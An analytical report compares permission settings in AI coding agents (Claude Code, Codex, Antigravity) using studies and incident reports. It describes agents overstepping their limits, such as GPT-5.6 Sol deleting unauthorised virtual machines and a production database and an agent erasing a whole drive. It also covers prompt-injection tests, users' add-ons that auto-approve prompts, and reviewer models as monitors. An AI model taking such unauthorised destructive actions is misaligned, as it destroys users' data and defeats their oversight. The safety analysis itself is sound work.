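For that comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

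Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, and 110 would still have got through. For users who behave like these testers, a prompt on top of automatic review would add almost no protection.

The study also measured fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may have occurred because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner and so make up more of the later sample, but it fits the approval figures from ordinary use.

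The study's main weakness is that the testers risked nothing by approving a dangerous command, because they were working on someone else's code and no such command ever ran. A developer connected to the company's live database may well read more carefully. But real users refuse only 3% of prompts, which does not suggest that they are very vigilant.

The study may also have overstated how well the reviewer works, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and did not come from the agent's own attempt to do the task. A real mistake usually looks like a reasonable part of the job, and the reviewer has to work out whether the user would have wanted it. The reviewer scored a little lower, at 83%, on the 52 real cases in March, but with so few cases the gap could be due to chance, and Anthropic had worked on the reviewer between the two tests.

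#### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 or more out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm this serious that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

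This comparison draws on real projects and real losses, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been more skilled or have given it easier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so 6.3% is not the rate of harm across all manual sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions in the two modes for different reasons, the shares could differ even if the underlying rates of harm were the same. Auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, because fewer prompts interrupt them, so a comparison per action might have shown a larger gap in auto mode's favour.

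The two studies have rather different flaws, yet both found a benefit, so it is fairly credible that one exists. Its size is much less certain. Anthropic also reported outside tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and by Trajectory Labs, which included Codex's Auto-review, but both used deliberate attacks and so are less relevant to carelessness.

### How much depends on bypass mode

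As a rough model, suppose a fraction *b* of sessions run in bypass mode, where nothing stops a dangerous command, and the default check in the remaining sessions stops a fraction *r* of dangerous commands. If dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session, the check stops (1 − *b*) × *r* of them overall.

If *b* is 25%, from the June figures, and *r* comes from the study of paid testers, manual approval in the other sessions would stop 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%, of all dangerous commands, and auto mode in those sessions would stop 0.75 × 89%, or about 67%. The table applies this calculation to 1,000 dangerous commands, with a few variations.

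| Situation | Stopped | Get through | Of those, from bypass sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter in bypass mode, the rest manual | 102 | 898 | 250 (28%) |
| A quarter in bypass mode, the rest auto | 667 | 333 | 250 (75%) |
| A quarter in bypass mode, the rest with a perfect reviewer | 750 | 250 | 250 (100%) |
| An eighth in bypass mode, the rest auto | 779 | 221 | 125 (56%) |

Changing the default makes a large difference on these numbers, but afterwards three quarters of the commands that get through come from bypass sessions. Persuading half of the bypass users to switch to auto mode would then stop about 111 more commands per thousand, compared with 83 more if the reviewer were made perfect. A new default does little to persuade these users, because starting Claude Code with the bypass flag overrides it. Auto mode might still attract them by being nearly as convenient.

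The calculation depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- The testers' results carry over to real users and real mistakes. If the reviewer catches only 83%, as in March, the 67% becomes 62%.
- Everyone outside bypass mode reads prompts about as well as the testers did. Users with very broad allow-rules see fewer prompts, so manual approval may stop even less than the table implies.
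- Bypass sessions produce as many dangerous commands as the others. If they run longer and produce twice as many, auto mode in the remaining sessions stops only 53% overall.
- The share of sessions in bypass mode stays at a quarter after the default changes.

The table also counts commands, and not every command that gets through does harm. The 250 would matter far less if most bypass sessions ran in disposable containers. Anthropic is best placed to find out how many do, and that figure would be worth publishing.

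### Whether fewer prompts make use safer

Anthropic argues that constant permission prompts make people less safe, because they stop reading them, write broad allow-rules or switch to bypass mode. By this argument, automatic review should protect most of them better because it isn't subject to fatigue. The evidence supports this for people who approve prompts without reading them, and a great many people seem to do so.

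One objection is that auto mode also encourages people to leave agents alone for longer. Anthropic promotes it partly on this basis. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou started an agent that ran from ten in the evening until five in the morning and left three pull requests (proposed code changes) to look at. Zhou credits auto mode with making this kind of work possible.

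On the testers' figures, manual approval lets through about 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode about 11%, so users would have to generate nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let more through in total. With the 17% miss rate from March, they would have to generate about five times as many. The nine-fold increase in time between interruptions doesn't show how much more work agents do, because much of it must come from removing prompts that used to interrupt the same work. Anthropic found that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produced about 25% more pull requests. That is a loose measure of how much work agents do, but it suggests an increase far below five-fold. Judged by the number of dangerous commands, Anthropic's argument holds up well for a typical user.

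Damage depends on how soon someone notices a mistake, as well as on that number. A person who approves prompts without reading them may still notice within minutes that the agent has gone wrong, whereas an agent left running overnight can build on a mistake for hours. A single bad deletion does the same harm either way, but an agent that has misunderstood its task can cause more trouble the longer it continues.

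Auto mode also weakens another check, Claude's own clarifying questions. Anthropic notes that the mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask them. In the February study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, so its questions accounted for a large part of the supervision. Anthropic's training encourages these pauses, so auto mode works against that training. The reviewer makes up for some of this by refusing actions that the user hasn't clearly authorised, but it can't prevent Claude from spending seven hours on harmless work that isn't what the user wanted.

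Anthropic has also relaxed its advice about isolation. At the launch in March, it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By September, it listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an additional defence. A user who follows the newer advice relies entirely on the reviewer, which misses somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of dangerous actions. That is probably not reckless for a project with a recent backup, but it is for a production database, and Anthropic still recommends that people review such changes themselves.

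The customers Vorwerck interviewed follow that advice. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Zhou switches to manual review before Claude comments on other teams' code. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three decided for themselves where the reviewer wasn't good enough. A careless user may never consider this, and Claude Code does not require users to turn off auto mode before giving an agent access to a production database.

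## Codex: the sandbox, Full Access, and the July 2026 file deletions

Claude Code's default protection depends on a second model judging each risky command correctly. OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox, which limits what any command can reach, reviewed or not. In July 2026, several people running Codex without the sandbox reported that it had deleted their files. OpenAI then had to decide how much to protect customers who used a mode it had already labelled dangerous.

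### Two settings and their default

Codex's sandbox mode determines where the agent's commands can write and whether they can use the network, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask. According to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, the agent by default works freely inside the project folder and needs approval to write anywhere else or to use the network.

Two details make this default safer than it sounds. If the project folder isn't under version control (a system such as Git that records earlier versions of files), Codex recommends a read-only mode, in which it must ask before any edit. If the folder uses Git, the sandbox lets the agent read the history but not change it. If the agent wrecks the project, the user can therefore restore it from that history, except for any work they hadn't saved there.

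The settings are separate, so a user can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. A command that needs to go outside the sandbox then fails. The table applies four combinations of settings to the earlier example, in which the agent, working in the folder `site`, tries to delete photographs to free up space.

| Setting | Photographs in `site-old`, next to the project | Photographs inside `site` |
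|---|---|---|
| Default | Codex asks the user | Deleted |
| Auto-review | A reviewer model decides, and should refuse | Deleted |
| No prompts, sandbox on | The deletion fails | Deleted |
| Full Access | Deleted | Deleted |

Leaving an agent to run overnight without prompts is reasonable if the sandbox is on and the project has a backup. Codex used to have a shortcut for this setup, `--full-auto`, which OpenAI never properly documented but many people used in scripts. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI finished removing the shortcut in August, so scripts now have to specify a sandbox mode. OpenAI also changed the sandbox on Linux and Windows so that a failure blocks access to forbidden paths instead of allowing it. These changes make it harder to run without the sandbox's protection by accident, but they don't stop users from turning it off on purpose.

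### Full Access

Full Access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. To enable it on the command line, the user has to type `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` or `--yolo`. In its documentation, OpenAI calls the setting "Dangerous full access", gives it an "elevated risk" badge and marks it "not recommended". The setting also switches web search from OpenAI's stored copies of pages to live ones, which gives an attacker more chances to plant instructions where the agent will read them.

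OpenAI recommends Full Access in one situation. The Linux sandbox may not work inside a container such as Docker, so OpenAI tells users to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex with Full Access inside it. Removing the setting would break that arrangement. But Codex also allows Full Access on an ordinary laptop, and the problems come from that use.

OpenAI foresaw this kind of accident early on. The first version of the Codex agent ran in OpenAI's own containers, but the *Codex system card* for that version noted that if Codex ran on a user's computer, its mistakes could include accidental data destruction "within directories it can write to". In Full Access, that means every folder the user can change.

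OpenAI is stricter with its own employees than with individual subscribers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes administrator rules that allow only the read-only and project-folder sandbox modes and that staff cannot override. OpenAI offers the same controls to other employers, but individual subscribers get a warning label instead.

### Auto-review and the reasons people leave the default

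Until April 2026, Codex users who were tired of the prompts had few convenient options short of Full Access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes what those users did. Its authors work at OpenAI, and some of its evidence comes from their colleagues.

Many approval prompts concern routine actions, such as fetching a web page or running a short script, and an agent working in the background has to wait for an answer each time. Some users switched to Full Access, and others wrote rules that let whole classes of commands run outside the sandbox. Inside OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so the agent could start a second agent with no limits. A third group kept the prompts but approved commands they didn't understand.

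Claude Code's users responded to permission prompts in much the same ways, but a sandbox can annoy users further by blocking ordinary work. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they turned on Full Access because the sandboxed agent could not create files without running Python scripts. The user lost about 240 GB of data roughly a day later.

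OpenAI offers Auto-review as an alternative for these users. The sandbox stays on, and a separate agent answers the approval requests. It refuses anything it rates as a critical risk, allows low- and medium-risk actions if its policy permits them, and approves high-risk actions only if the user has clearly authorised them. Like Claude Code's reviewer, it should block the deletion of `site-old`.

To show the effect, Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

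- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 needed approval and went to the reviewer.
- The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of three.

OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that its employees had approved themselves. This shows that Auto-review is convenient, but it is weak evidence of good judgement, because the employees may have approved some requests out of approval fatigue.

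The safety tests are more informative. Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers used synthetic cases. In some, the agent overreached by sending data somewhere unintended, weakening security or doing something irreversible, and the reviewer refused 90.3% of these. That is slightly above both results for Anthropic's reviewer, but the cases were different, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better.

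Codex runs unreviewed actions in a sandbox, which Claude Code's auto mode doesn't require. Auto mode sends most shell commands to its reviewer, whereas in OpenAI's sample the Codex reviewer checked only 7% of actions, because the sandbox already limited the rest. A bad command that never reaches the Codex reviewer can therefore do little damage outside the project folder, but one that the reviewer wrongly approves can do more.

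Several rules keep the agent from retrying until the reviewer approves. OpenAI instructs the agent not to seek the same result another way after a refusal. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for that exact action and a single retry, and the reviewer can refuse again. This is a firmer limit than a permission prompt, though a determined user can still restart Codex in Full Access.

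Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and the team doesn't expect any system of this type to offer certainty.

OpenAI released Auto-review as an option that users at first had to select in the settings. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a flag added in August, `--approve-for-me`, that turns it on from the command line. Until then, `--yolo` had been easier to turn on than Auto-review.

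### What OpenAI knew about GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

The finding came from a simulation in which OpenAI had each model continue partial records of its employees' coding sessions from the same point. Another model simulated the results of commands, so they could not damage real systems. An automatic monitor graded each continuation for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI never observed Sol acting on one.

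Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low and cautioned that its employees' work differs from its customers'. It attributed much of the behaviour to the model's tendency to push to finish the task and to treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed.

In one real case, an employee authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone. OpenAI's staff normally work under the restrictions described above, so a sandbox and a reviewer may not have been enough to prevent this. But these machines may have had different settings,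 since OpenAI tests several configurations internally.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had also dropped the extra instructions that told earlier models to be careful about overwriting files. It relied on training instead, partly so that the model could work more independently. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's test of avoiding data loss, and level with it when the score also counted finishing the task. But the test measures whether a model overwrites a user's changes during a coding task, so a good score is weak evidence that the model will avoid running a clean-up command on the wrong folder.

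The problem was public before most customers could use the model. During the limited early release, thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that Sol's willingness to ignore users' restrictions was a practical worry as well as a long-term one. OpenAI gave users sound advice in the system card, which was to supervise the model's work, particularly over long runs, but few customers read system cards.

### The reports in July

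The best-known case involved Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer had given Codex a clean-up task in Ultra, a mode for highly autonomous work. A sub-agent, a helper started by the main agent, misread the location of a folder and deleted most of the home directory on Shumer's Mac. The database describes it as a review sub-agent, but it was apparently not Auto-review, which has nothing to review in Full Access. Codex detected and stopped the deletion, but most of the files were already gone. Shumer then warned others not to give GPT-5.6 full access on any machine that mattered.

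Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted an entire production database. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that Lemos had asked only for a small set of test data to try out an app on his own computer. Sol produced the data, ran its tests, and then began cleaning up data on its own initiative. Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier, so he lost much less than he could have.

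Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, reviewed these and other cases and found that every reported deletion had happened in Full Access, without a sandbox. We would expect this if the sandbox works, since people whose agents tried and failed to delete a folder have no deletion to report. But most reported deletions would also come from Full Access if most people doing long autonomous work were already using it, so the pattern can't show how much safer the sandbox makes the average session.

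One account in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* doesn't fit the pattern. A Mac user's Documents folder emptied even though the sandbox was on and Codex was set to ask for approval. The session log contained no command that would have emptied it, and the Trash changed a few seconds before the agent ran anything. That points to a fault in the app itself, if Codex was responsible at all. The sandbox limits the agent's commands but doesn't protect against errors elsewhere in the program.

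### The mistake with `$HOME`

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, published an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and that the deletions most commonly happened when Full Access was on, the sandbox and Auto-review were off, and the model tried to change the `$HOME` setting.

`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs look up. It normally holds the location of the user's home directory, where most people keep nearly all their files. Sol was trying to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder and then deleted the home directory, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

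An error like this is easy to make. An agent might point `$HOME` at a scratch folder for a test, then delete `$HOME` when the test ends. If the change applied only to the first command, the second deletes the real home directory. The deletion command looks the same whichever folder `$HOME` refers to, so a user who skimmed the prompt might well have approved it.

Under the default sandbox, the command would have failed on almost everything in the home directory. It could still have deleted the project's files if the project folder was inside the home directory, but the Git history would have survived.

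Sottiaux's explanation matches Shumer's case. It does not seem to cover that of Lemos, whose database the agent deleted during cleanup after finishing the job. That looks more like the virtual machine case in the system card, where Sol's deletions were deliberate but it wrongly treated them as authorized. The deletions reported in July therefore probably had at least two causes, an accidental error and a tendency to exceed permissions, and only the first has a simple technical fix.

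Someone who gives an agent write access to a live database, with no sandbox and no review, is reckless in the sense used here, even if they have a recent backup. OpenAI's terms make the customer responsible, but the company didn't put all the blame on its users. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as saying that OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way even in Full Access.

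### What OpenAI changed

In July, Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, steps to guide more users towards safer modes, and extra safeguards in Codex. He also promised a detailed post-mortem within days. The fuller account came in August, and the published summaries of it are short and second-hand.

Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists OpenAI's mitigations as an instruction telling Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stricter automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and further safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Decoder, adds that Codex now checks the target of any deletion command before running it. OpenAI also closed a route by which users could enter Full Access by accident.

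OpenAI evidently kept Full Access. Neither summary mentions removing it, and OpenAI would have little reason to prevent people from accidentally entering a mode that no longer existed. The change makes Full Access harder to turn on by mistake, but users can apparently still choose it. It also suggests that some people who lost files may never have knowingly chosen to run without protection, in which case it would be unfair to call them reckless.

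The check on deletion targets matters more because it appears to also apply in Full Access. It resembles Claude Code's prompt before deleting a "critical path", and scripts may get past it in the same way. It also would not protect a database.

The further training is the only one of these measures that might also reduce overreaching. Customers get it automatically, but they have to install an update to get the check on deletions. Codex is open source, so other developers could copy the check into programs that run downloaded models.

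These fixes have not ended the complaints. In November 2026, lasertiger reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that Codex, running the later model gpt-6-sol, had wrecked a server it was only supposed to restart, at a cost of more than $10,000. One complaint can't establish how often this happens, but a check on `$HOME` would not have prevented this kind of damage.

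OpenAI could go further without abolishing Full Access. It could normally limit Full Access to isolated machines that the program recognises, as Anthropic could with bypass mode. It could also make Auto-review the default, as Anthropic has done with its equivalent. Auto-review had been available for nearly three months when the July deletions happened, so offering it as an option was not enough to get everyone who needed it to use it.

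### A test with hostile instructions

Settings protect only the people who leave them on, so the model's own behaviour matters most in a bypass mode. A July test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much models differ. Trajectory Labs ran Claude Code and Codex through 72 scenarios, ten times each. In every scenario, the agent read material containing hidden hostile instructions. The attack counted as successful if the agent took an irreversible action that could have harmed the user, such as sending private data to a stranger.

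| Model and setting | Runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Claude models, bypass mode (average) | 0.09% |
| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, these percentages correspond to 137 and 42 of 720 runs. The Claude models were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so if the average covers all three, 0.09% is two runs in 2,160.

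The Auto-review setting cut Sol's failures by about 70%, but the difference between the models was far larger. In this test, a Claude user who had removed every permission prompt was less likely to suffer a successful attack than a Codex user using Auto-review.

Anthropic paid for the test and published the results, which is a reason for some caution, but the design did not obviously favour it. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic and ran Sol at its highest reasoning setting. It had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them more effective against Claude. However, both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI's models did worse on the browser tasks, and the gap might have been smaller with those safeguards.

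OpenAI's own figures also show some weakness here. In the GPT-5.6 system card, Sol scored 0.910 for resisting known attacks through search and function calls, a clear improvement on GPT-5.4's 0.697 that still leaves room for failures like those Trajectory Labs found.

The Codex results are also dated. The test used version 0.144.5, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results on 7 August. The 5.83% measured with Auto-review might therefore be lower now. The new version would not affect the 19.03% measured in Full Access, because Auto-review does nothing in that mode.

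The test supports putting a lot of effort into training. Trained resistance to attacks does not interrupt the user, so there is little temptation to remove it.

But the test measured resistance to attackers, and a model that resists them well can still delete the wrong folder. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported a deletion with a familiar cause, a mix-up over a variable. Anthropic's safety system had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, shortly before the deletion. No attacker was involved, so a low attack success rate would not have prevented it.

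Training can also make a model more reckless. OpenAI suspects that Sol overreached partly because it was more persistent than GPT-5.5. Persistence is useful in an agent that has to work for hours, so training a model for long independent runs may improve the product while making overreach worse. A sandbox doesn't depend on training the right balance of persistence and restraint, so OpenAI has good reason to make it harder to run Codex without one on a machine that holds the only copy of someone's files.

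## Google Antigravity and Gemini CLI: approval settings and the add-ons that remove them

In July 2026, Codex users lost files because no prompt or sandbox protected their home directories from the agent. For much of that year, many users of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, complained instead that it kept asking for approval after they had told it to stop. Some installed add-ons that clicked the approval button automatically. Google did not intend any of this, but the episode gives some idea of how customers respond when they can't turn off a provider's prompts.

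### What each setting lets through

Antigravity comes as a desktop app, a code editor (the Antigravity IDE) and a terminal program (the Antigravity CLI). Its agent works on the user's computer, as Claude Code and Codex do, and can use Anthropic's Claude models as well as Google's own (Copes, 2026, *The complete guide to Google Antigravity*). Gemini CLI is a separate Google terminal program. The table draws on Google's tutorial *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* and Gemini CLI's *Core concepts*. The last column shows how each setting handles the earlier command that deletes `site-old`, the folder of photographs next to the project.

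| Program | Setting | What runs without a prompt | The deletion of `site-old` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity CLI | Strict | Reading | Antigravity asks |
| Antigravity CLI | Request Review (default) | Reading, and whatever the user has approved in advance | Antigravity asks |
| Antigravity CLI | Proceed in Sandbox | Commands inside the sandbox | It fails, or Antigravity asks to run it outside the sandbox |
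| Antigravity CLI | Always Proceed | Everything | The folder is gone |
| Gemini CLI | Default | Reading | Gemini CLI asks |
| Gemini CLI | Auto-edit | Also changes to files | Gemini CLI asks, because this is a shell command |
| Gemini CLI | YOLO | Everything | The folder is gone, unless the user has turned on the optional sandbox |

The tutorial oversimplifies two of these settings. It says Proceed in Sandbox runs commands in a container that cannot change the real machine's files, but Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, a third-party guide from October 2026, describes a sandbox that can write to the project folder. That would leave photographs inside `site` unprotected. The tutorial also says that Always Proceed never prompts, but according to Agentpedia, the user's own rules for blocking particular actions or requiring a prompt for them still apply.

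Gemini CLI also saves a snapshot of the project's files before the agent changes them, so a user can undo a bad edit even in YOLO mode. But the snapshot covers only the project, so it would not bring back `site-old`.

The desktop app groups its settings into four presets. Request Review prompts the user before every command. Default runs commands inside a sandbox and prompts the user about anything that needs to go outside it. Auto, which is still in preview, sends those requests to a reviewer model and prompts the user only about risky or irreversible ones. Turbo removes the prompts and the sandbox and gives the agent access to the whole disk.

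Auto has a sandbox like Codex's and a reviewer like Claude Code's, which are the main strengths of those products. The terminal program doesn't offer Auto on computers where the sandbox doesn't work. Agentpedia reports that Google also withholds Auto from business accounts, so those customers have to either answer prompts themselves or, if their administrators allow it, run with no checks.

Google's tutorial is less cautious than Google's default settings. It is meant for all levels, "including beginners", but a section headed "Living dangerously" instructs readers to start the program with every permission prompt off and ask it to write some news to a file. Google recommends care and suggests the mode for work that is "local and in your control". A beginner could easily take that to mean their own laptop, which probably holds the only copies of their files.

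### How the defaults changed

Antigravity launched in November 2025 with three settings for terminal commands. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* calls them Off, Auto and Turbo. Unlike the current preset of that name, the old Auto let the agent decide whether a command needed approval. It was the default, according to the March 2026 edition of Agentpedia's guide.

Researchers at the security company PromptArmor objected to this arrangement soon after the launch. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reports that they used hidden instructions to make the agent run commands and leak passwords. Antigravity barred the agent from opening certain files directly, but the agent printed their contents with a terminal command. Google acknowledged the problems and warned new users about them during set-up.

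PromptArmor was concerned with attackers, but the old default was also poorly suited to careless users. An agent that wrongly classifies a command as harmless will probably also classify it as not needing approval.

Google has since tightened the defaults, though unevenly. In *Antigravity CLI missing Gemini CLI features*, a user who described a "forced migration" from Gemini CLI complained that Antigravity edited files without asking, even with Request Review on. Google changed this in July 2026. The release notes for *antigravity-cli 1.1.0* describe a new default that pauses before each file change and shows the user the proposed edit.

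The sandbox took longer to become useful. At first it worked only on macOS and was off by default. The blogger DeepakNess tried it, found that it kept prompting for the same repair to a folder in the home directory, and turned it off, calling it "annoying as hell".

New users of the desktop app presumably now get the preset named Default, although Agentpedia does not confirm this. The default in the code editor is less clear. In August 2026, a user wrote in *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode* that a fresh installation started with full access. The user also wrote that sometimes, after choosing Proceed in Sandbox and closing the settings, they reopened them to find Antigravity back on Always Proceed.

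If that report is right, the missing sandbox was a worse fault than the unwanted prompts that drew most of the complaints, because users may not notice it until the agent deletes something.

### The deleted D: drive

Within weeks of the launch, an Antigravity agent erased a user's entire D: drive. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, a man who identified himself as Tassos M had asked it to clear a project's cache (temporary files that a program can recreate). The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which targets everything on the drive and bypasses the Recycle Bin. The `/q` turns off Windows' own confirmation prompt.

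Accounts of the case differ. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that Turbo was on and calls Tassos a developer. According to Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive*, The Register, a technology news site, contacted him and learned that he was a photographer and graphic designer from Greece. He was using Antigravity to build software for other photographers. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), which has an AI-generated summary, also describes him as a non-developer but adds that the agent bypassed safeguards, although there was no prompt to bypass if Turbo was on.

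The agent apologised and suggested recovery software, but Tassos could not get the files back. He did have copies of most of them on another drive, according to The Register's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Google said it was investigating.

Few, if any, settings available at the time would have protected Tassos without his help. By default, Antigravity limited the agent's file access to the project folder, but the command reached the whole drive. Either Tassos had widened that access or the restriction didn't cover terminal commands, and PromptArmor's tests make the second more likely. The first version of the sandbox would not have helped on Windows. An approval prompt might have helped, since the path "d:\" is short and fairly alarming, but Tassos, a photographer, would still have had to know what `rmdir` does.

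Tassos blamed himself for trusting the tool, and Google for building it with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". His complaint about Google seems fair. A check for commands that would erase a whole drive is easy to write, and both Claude Code and Codex now check the targets of some deletions. Agentpedia warns that Antigravity in Turbo mode treats a command like `rm -rf` no differently from a routine test. Users who want such a check in that mode apparently have to write the rule themselves.

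More accusations followed. In one, *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a user says an agent wiped the C: drive of a Windows laptop on 21 July. The account is unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

### The prompts that would not go away

By February 2026, Google had renamed its most permissive setting Always Proceed, but the setting had no effect for some users. *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect* (2026), a bug report on Google's developer forum, describes a user who chose it, put every command on the approved list, and still had to click "Run" each time. The user searched the program's code and found nothing that read the setting, though this is weak evidence because the released code had been through a tool that shortens names. Another user more convincingly suggested that Antigravity applied the setting when someone changed it but did not check the saved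 choice when the next command came up.

Google replied that its engineers were investigating and later said the problem should be resolved, but users kept reporting it in several newer versions. Some may have had a different problem. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a reply apparently from Google's support staff explained that browser access had its own list of permissions, which Turbo did not cover.

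The February report complained of "constant babysitting" and listed the prompts as a disadvantage against Cursor, a rival product. *True YOLO Mode*, a feature request, reports that changing every relevant setting and installing an add-on did not stop the prompts. These users had some reason to call the prompts a fault, because the setting Google offered them didn't work.

Other developers made extensions that approved the agent's requests automatically where Google's setting did not. One forum user counted at least 19. The most popular, YoloMode, had 288,144 downloads, and the next three had about 266,000, 192,000 and 155,000. Downloads for all the extensions in the user's table totaled slightly more than a million.

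According to Agentpedia, some of these extensions press the buttons through a connection meant for debugging, and one alters Antigravity's own files. Either method gives an attacker another way in. An extension that clicks every button may also click "Always Allow", which can leave a permission in place long after the session ends. A forum user also noticed that when the agent tried to ask a question, the extension usually made it continue before the user could answer.

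So some people who wanted Google's bypass mode ended up with a less safe substitute. Always Proceed at least has a list of forbidden commands and doesn't require users to trust a stranger's code.

### What the download counts can show

The counts make it fairly clear that many people wanted fewer approval prompts and that removing them took no technical skill, but the counts are a poor measure of how many people succeeded.

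One person can account for several downloads, since the extensions often failed and users had reason to try one after another. If everyone who downloaded any extension on the list had also downloaded YoloMode, the million downloads would represent at most 288,000 people, and fewer if the counter included updates or downloads to a second computer. The counts also do not measure how many people kept an extension after trying it.

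Five of the extensions on the list also appear in the same user's list of tools for monitoring usage quotas, so some people probably downloaded them to monitor quotas. The list also shows 88,321 downloads for each of two extensions with different names, which looks like a copying error.

Even an exact count of the add-ons' users would include people who ran Antigravity safely in a virtual machine. Without the total number of Antigravity users, the figures also can't show whether auto-accepting was common or limited to a minority.

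### Determined users and everyone else

An approval prompt on the user's own machine cannot stop someone determined to remove it. Google could make the add-ons that remove it harder to build, for example by having Antigravity refuse to start if its files have been altered. But the command result that Google's server receives looks the same whether a person or a script approved the command. A user could also leave Antigravity and connect a different agent program to Google's API.

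Google's API terms forbid developers to automatically bypass requests for human confirmation, which is very close to what these extensions do, although those terms may not cover an ordinary Antigravity user. Google has suspended accounts over the use of OpenClaw, but on the forum it treated the unwanted prompts as a bug to fix. Punishing people for getting around those prompts would have been hard to justify, because Google's own settings were supposed to turn them off.

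But most people who dislike prompts are probably not that determined. One forum user wrote that none of the suggested extensions seemed to work, and complained of having to sit at the computer and approve every command. The bug did restrain people in this position, because they could not leave the agent alone overnight. They may still have approved commands without reading them, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts.

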